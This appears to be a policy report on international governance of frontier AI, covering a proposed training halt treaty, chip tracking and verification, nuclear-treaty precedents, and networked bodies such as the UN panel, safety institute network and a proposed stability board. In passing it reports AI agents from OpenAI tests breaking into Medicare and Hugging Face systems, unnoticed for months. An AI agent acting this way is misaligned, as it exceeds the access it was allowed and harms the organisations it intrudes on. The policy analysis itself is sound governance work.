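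The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing hardware than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Members would first impose sanctions on violators, but could go as far as disrupting a project. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

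These limits would affect sovereign AI programmes as well as the leading companies. Switzerland couldn't train another Apertus of the same size. Singapore, which adapts foreign models, might be able to continue if inspectors counted only the new training. By the usual estimate, training a 70-billion-weight model on 200 billion more tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² operations, which would need approval but is below the threshold for the ban.

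Scher and colleagues warn that if an existing model can cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as training. This problem seems to have begun with models like Mythos 5, which the US government considered too dangerous for foreigners.

| Design | Who joins | What it controls | How members check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Any state that wants to trade with members | National rules for civilian AI | Audits of regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and perhaps chips |
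| Agency and chip treaty | American allies first, probably without China | Large training runs and chip exports | Chip registry, remote monitoring, inspections | No new advanced chips |
| Monopoly | Ideally every major power | The means to build the most advanced AI | Tracking chips outside the shared body | Undecided |
| Halt | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Training runs, chips and some research | Monitored sites, interviews, intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption |

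### Finding the chips

All but the first of these designs depend on knowing where the chips are. New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, with memory from only three suppliers. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. Belfield suggests checking a chip's location later by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

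Finding the chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Its researchers traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but identified the sites of only 15%. They looked only for large data centres, so a full search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

Satellites help find the largest data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles a hotel's, and 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

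The treaty's limit determines whether a small hidden site matters. When Switzerland trained its largest Apertus model, each chip did roughly 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The table applies that rate to hidden sites of different sizes.

| Chips | Would satellites find the site? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 13 months | More than 100 years |
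| 1,000 | Unlikely | 6 weeks | 11 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone disguised it | 4 days | 13 months |
| 100,000 | Very likely | 10 hours | 6 weeks |

Inspectors could therefore rely heavily on satellites to police a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. If the limit were 10²⁴, a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed it in six weeks. This helps explain the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft, since 16 chips would need almost seven years to reach 10²⁴. But inspectors would need sales records and informants to find groups of chips that small. Other proposals set the threshold as high as 10²⁷.

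Even a high limit gets harder to police as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. This is the main reason they propose restricting research.

### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the developer's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several methods, which could work together like this:

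1. The developer declares what its chips did and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the records. This short code would change if anyone altered the records, but it doesn't reveal what they contain.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the work at random and rerun them on a small, secure group of computers that both sides trust. The results should match the records.
3. Sensors measure the chips' electricity use to estimate how much computing they did in total. If the declared work explains only 60% of it, the developer has to account for the rest.
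4. Inspectors test the declared model for whatever the treaty forbids, such as help with making weapons.

Very little of this equipment is ready. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to fingerprint everything passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. A secret training run would be much less useful if its owner couldn't get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

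Electricity readings could also expose false declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from Nvidia chips in which training was hidden inside work declared as inference. Checks built into the chips could reveal the most, but rival governments would have to trust the manufacturer.

Baker and colleagues think the methods closest to ready are interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. All three depend on people talking, so they may fail where a state can frighten its researchers into silence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspections are also feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which include taking apart sample chips and watching constantly for deception, aren't yet feasible. If inspectors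 can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

Fear of spying could still prevent an agreement. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks of AI chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Governments have more to lose than companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting a country's missiles doesn't make them less destructive, whereas a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it.

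Detection also has to come early enough for other states to respond. A government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit in ten hours. A run just over the limit wouldn't produce superintelligence, but the government could keep the run going. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because people need chips to run today's useful models. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a violator by a decade or more.

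### The Baruch Plan and the IAEA

The United States still had a nuclear monopoly in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to the UN. The plan proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control atomic energy, manage nuclear materials and conduct inspections. CSET attributes the plan's failure to tensions with the Soviet Union.

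The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which Moscow rejected. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

An AI agreement could run into the same problem. American companies are ahead, so the United States would lose its lead under a common limit, while China would have to admit inspectors to sites it might prefer to keep secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits are easiest to agree before one side gets far ahead. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, and a leader that confident has little reason to bargain. The American lead in AI is only months, so it may be easier to trade away than a monopoly.

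The IAEA, founded in 1957, took a narrower approach. It keeps accounts of nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It also helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully, which gives them a reason to join. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But if the IAEA finds a violation, it can only refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

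The great powers haven't accepted inspections as intrusive as those they expect of other countries. An AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly might therefore inspect a Canadian data centre thoroughly but have little access to the American and Chinese ones that matter most.

The accounting used for nuclear material also works better for chips than for models. Stolen uranium lowers the total, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files will find nothing missing.

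### Would the great powers agree?

The American government doesn't currently want a world authority. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax". His administration had earlier complained in its AI Action Plan that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations", according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. There are some signs that this position is shifting, though. The Straits Times reports that on 20 September senior American and Chinese leaders promised more talks on AI safety. The voluntary White House accord signed nine days later says it may eventually make sense to turn its safety steps into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

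Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Countries banned biological weapons when nuclear weapons already served as a deterrent, and the Soviet Union broke the treaty, which had no system for checking compliance. The United States accepted limits on missile defences when they didn't work well, and left that treaty when the technology began to look promising. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger wouldn't accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. They may be right, but their plan depends on leaders in both Washington and Beijing coming to believe the risk is that high.

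The declaration's signatories could set up a certification scheme without the United States, but to impose its main penalty they would have to ban American AI. This would cut off their own users, as the order of June 2026 did. Certificates could still help them compare suppliers and attach conditions to imports.

### Votes, power and delay

Kenya and Norway signed the September declaration, but under MIRI's draft they would have no vote on the executive council unless its first members invited them. The usual defence of unequal votes is that powerful states won't join without extra influence. Trager and colleagues describe several ways to give them that influence, such as weighted votes or permanent seats. The IAEA's board reserves places for the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology, so a country can gain or lose its place as its abilities change. A similar rule would give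 American and Chinese officials strong influence at first without guaranteeing it for ever, and other countries could share the remaining seats.

The body itself might become dangerous, especially if it had a monopoly. One state could gain control of it and shut the others out, or its staff could use its models to take power themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring each major power to enter a digital key before any large training run could begin. They also suggest building the data centre somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it if the body became dangerous. That might restrain the staff, but it would also let each of those powers threaten everyone who relied on the body's models.

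Enforcement tools create a similar risk. Belfield mentions chips that would slow down or stop unless someone regularly renewed their permission to run. Whoever controlled that permission would have more control than export rules now give Washington. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a tool, which seems the least a middle power should demand.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent AI. This is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but a less convincing one against national regulation, which could restrain companies without creating a world authority.

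Negotiations may also take too long. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for binding international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A year later, 20 governments were still asking others to "explore" an institution. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded. If the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a computing limit proposed at the start of talks would be 81 times too high after just four years.

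Trager and colleagues think states could agree on an organisation's structure within six months of a summit and settle the standards later. A small group of states could begin and let others join. Some practical work could also start before a treaty. Belfield estimates that a basic chip registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five of them are American, so the US could have most of a registry running before agreeing anything with China.

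## Can frontier AI be governed by networks of states, regulators and companies?

Governments already do some of what a world authority would do through separate groups, none of which has authority over the others. Scientists report to the UN, testing institutes compare methods, finance officials warn banks, and the companies that build frontier models write many of their own safety rules. This arrangement is called networked governance, and scholars were debating its merits long before frontier AI existed.

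### Networks of officials and regime complexes

In *A New World Order* (2004), the American scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that a state's regulators, judges and legislators form networks with their counterparts abroad, so it is wrong to picture the state as a single actor that deals with the world through its foreign ministry. Some of these networks exchange information, some help members enforce their laws, and others bring national rules into line. They need no treaty, and officials keep their domestic legal powers. Slaughter saw them as a way to get global rules without a global government.

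Central bankers worked through a network when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. By 17 April, officials and the big Canadian banks had discussed the model at a Bank of Canada meeting, and its governor, Tiff Macklem, had talked to the chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to Narcity's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* (2026). The central bankers didn't have to negotiate a mandate first, but they could only prepare banks for the model because central banks have no authority over Anthropic.

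In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy as a "regime complex", a loosely linked set of institutions that deal with the same problem without a hierarchy. They thought this could work better than one comprehensive treaty, because governments can treat different parts of the problem differently and change course as they learn. They also warned that institutions that fit together badly could end in gridlock. Their criteria for judging a regime complex include whether its parts are compatible, whether its rules are clear enough to show when someone breaks them, and whether anyone is accountable for the results.

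Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the debate over centralised governance to AI in a 2020 paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They argued that a single body carries more political weight and is easier for states with few diplomats to attend than a dozen forums. But they also argued that it is slow to set up and hard to change, and that it has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, since demanding rules keep countries out and weak ones achieve little.

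When several international bodies cover the same issue, a state can take it to whichever one suits it, a practice called forum-shopping. This can weaken rules, but it can also let states get round a blocked institution. In "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that being locked into a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They advised monitoring whether the scattered institutions organised themselves.

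### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* explains that the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly later appointed 40 experts to serve until February 2029. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, even though the panel can't prescribe policy.

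The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's central difficulty is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it leaves others to draw policy conclusions from the evidence.

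The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is supposed to do that. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" in the opening session. But in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments came to ask for computing power and training rather than limits on American laboratories. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, and its mandate provides for just one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

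### The G7, the G20 and the US–China channel

The G7 is small enough to agree on more detail. In 2023 its Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct for AI developers, and companies can now report publicly on how they follow the code. The G7 updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the texts from the leaders' summit in France a month later didn't mention it. The summit opened three days after Washington cut off Anthropic's models, and the leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, objected to leaders and executives taking part while everyone else watched (Finlay 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

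The G20 has a wider membership, and in September its ministers endorsed an American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It asks members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and to limit new regulation to gaps that those rules can't fill. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* says the principles also call on members to avoid creating new AI regulators, but the published text contains no such line. China and Russia backed the principles, which are not binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider them on 14 and 15 December.

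Less than three weeks later, Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the European Commission signed the Call for Control, which proposes a new international institution. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because the Carolina Principles allow "engagement in international discussions". But a government can quote whichever one suits it, which is the kind of incompatibility Keohane and Victor warned about.

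After President Xi Jinping met President Trump in September, the American side announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, so nobody can check whether either side is keeping to it.

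The channel could still be valuable. If an agent from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But officials can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI didn't notice its agent's break-in at Medicare for about two months.

### The network of testing institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China isn't among them. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that some members blocked a new name in July 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that in December the members agreed to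 become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

Members have run joint tests since the beginning. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how a test was set up could change the scores. This matters for law as well as science, because a legal limit on a model's capabilities means little if two honest laboratories get different results. Later exercises covered more languages and tested AI agents.

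In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which tells outside evaluators how to choose and run existing tests. For example, evaluators should use the same scoring rules for every model, but may need to word questions differently to bring out each model's full ability. Testers who use automatic scoring may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can mark easily, so the guidance recommends checking a sample against human judgement.

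The guidance does not cover attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or how to interpret the results. It was published in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would have done little to prevent that accident. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will address agents next.

The network can't make a developer hand over a model. Each institute has only the access that companies or its own government give it, and members remain loyal to their own countries. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, said in February that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). However, a government can give the network's methods legal force. The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, already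 requires reproducible evaluations, and shared methods make reproducibility easier to judge.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

Canada wants a body for AI like the Financial Stability Board (FSB). G20 leaders set up the FSB in April 2009, during the financial crisis, by enlarging a forum that the G7 had created ten years earlier. Its members include bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, as well as finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the EU and 24 countries and territories, including China and Russia.

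The FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system, agrees on standards by consensus and checks whether members apply them. In a peer review, officials from other members examine a country's rules and publish their criticisms. The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or duties, so a government that ignores a standard may face embarrassment and difficult questions from the IMF, but it will not be fined.

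This has been enough to change some laws. In 2015 the FSB agreed that the world's most important banks should be able to absorb losses of at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets by 2022, so that taxpayers wouldn't have to rescue them. Members then wrote versions of the rule into national law. But when Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss government set aside the plan it had prepared based on FSB standards and arranged a takeover by UBS, backed by public guarantees. The FSB could only review the decision afterwards, and in 2024 a peer review recommended stronger powers for the Swiss regulator.

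The same weakness affects the Financial Stability Board's work on cheaper and faster international payments. The Board acknowledged in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (November 2026) that meaningful progress would depend on what national authorities and companies did.

The FSB has already issued advice about AI in finance. In June 2026 it published draft practices that suggested banks could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final version, published in October after a public consultation, dropped that idea and warned that agents don't reason like people, PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The FSB took four months to finalise the advice and correct a doubtful idea, which is quick for an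 international body. But the advice isn't binding, and it is for banks that use AI, not the companies that build it.

### A stability board for AI

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September 2026 that a "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December, he said the board was urgently needed but would not confirm that it will be created (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

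*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) suggested this before Canada did. It proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board that would bring national regulators together and deal directly with the largest technology companies. It also proposed a scientific panel, which the UN has since created, and a body to manage rivalry between the United States and China.

| | Financial Stability Board | Canada's proposal | Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal |
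|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators | Undecided; perhaps G7 or G20 countries | Technical officials, with direct links to companies |
| Main task | Find risks, agree on standards, review members | Evaluate models before release | Prevent and respond to AI crises |
| Power over companies | None; members use their own laws | Undecided | Remove dangerous open models, or direct governments to do so |

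Both proposals go beyond what the FSB can do. National regulators, rather than the FSB, inspect banks, and they have powers to demand records and withdraw licences. A board that tested unreleased models would need access to them, and most are in the United States. Bremmer and Suleyman's board would need power to give orders, which the FSB has never had. Even with that power, it couldn't recall weights people had already downloaded.

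A closer copy of the FSB would leave testing to national institutes, agree on what they should test for, and send officials from other countries to review how well each institute tests. Canada could start this with a few willing countries. But peer review assesses how regulators use their powers, so it requires regulators that have them. Every important host country has such regulators for banking, whereas a frontier AI developer needs no licence to operate, and US federal testing is officially voluntary. Reviewers could publish criticism of the American scheme only if the US government let them see it, and the government has kept its framework secret.

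Choosing the forum is also difficult. Solomon told BetaKit that the board could be created through the G7 or the G20. Of the two, only the G20 includes China, but the United States holds its presidency until the end of 2026 and decides who attends. Washington shut South Africa out of the year's meetings, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. It also didn't invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the December summit. Britain takes over next, but Portfolio's *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit* (2026) reports that it will focus mainly on debt and international finance, with a summit in November 2027. The FSB was created in response to a crisis that had already hurt the American economy, and an AI board may have to wait for a similar crisis.

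### Do companies hold the powers of states?

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to take part in governing AI because they thought governments had already lost much of their control. They described a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. They predicted that a handful of businesses would largely determine the course of AI for the next few years, whatever politicians in Brussels or Washington did. They would still give states the final veto. Suleyman ran an AI developer at the time, so he had an interest in companies being included.

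Some later events fit the claim. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, sets tests for them, and specifies the safeguards the company must add when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The company usually runs the tests and judges the results itself, and it can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless developer could lower standards elsewhere.

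Companies also decide who gets a model first, so EU officials had to go to California to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. A foreign ministry might once have made such a request to another government, which, unlike a company, would have answered to voters.

The American government, however, has overruled developers when it wanted to, as it did in June with Anthropic's two models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Even Italy, with a much smaller market, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT. A company can refuse the state as a customer much more easily than it can resist the state's legal powers. But when Anthropic refused the armed forces some uses of its models, the government blacklisted it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

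Bremmer and Suleyman were right that companies would take most of the everyday decisions, but wrong to treat Brussels and Washington as being in the same position. Developers have considerable power over foreign governments that want their models. A developer's own government can take that power away, and companies govern mostly where that government chooses not to.

### When rivals agree on safety

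Companies that tried to govern together would also face problems under competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models for six months, customers would get less than they would under competition, much as they do under a cartel.

Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society said that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

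In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim looks weak if the executives only asked for legislation, since American law generally lets rivals lobby together. It would be much stronger if they privately agreed on dates.

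Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak helps it protect users without reducing what anyone sells. The same is true of the auditors and monitoring that companies promised in September's White House accord, but a joint limit on training does reduce output. In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the competition experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

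A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. An American waiver would protect them only from American competition law, and wouldn't bring in the Chinese developers who might overtake them.

### Speed, forum-shopping and accountability

Networks can be slow. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention for more than a decade. These governments agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but disagree on whether to write new rules. The talks work by consensus, so a few objectors can block the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, while others replied that existing law was enough.

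Supporters could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or outside the UN altogether, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997. This kind of forum-shopping would be useful. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and frontier AI rules without the United States and China would miss nearly all the developers that matter.

Other states are joining rival groups. By July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, had 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, and that experts at a private discussion in July feared the two groups would split the debate. A government looking for chips or cheap models can choose between the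 two groups, but neither has offered binding safety rules.

It is also hard to know whom to blame when a network does badly. Each official answers to a government at home, but none is responsible for what the group decides or fails to decide. The FSB consults regulators from many non-member countries, but they have no vote. Companies that take part answer mainly to their owners. Networks have some advantages in accountability over a treaty body, since a parliament can refuse to adopt a standard it dislikes, though few legislators follow the meetings closely enough to try.

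So far, networks have been best at producing shared evidence, comparing tests and passing on warnings. Broad groups like the Dialogue have discussed almost everything but agreed on little. The ten-member institute network has agreed on more, but only about measurement. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's dilemma would suggest both results. No network has stopped a training run, delayed a release or secured a country's access to a model. Nor has any network made developers report accidents to the countries affected, so Australia found out about the Medicare break-in when OpenAI chose to tell it.
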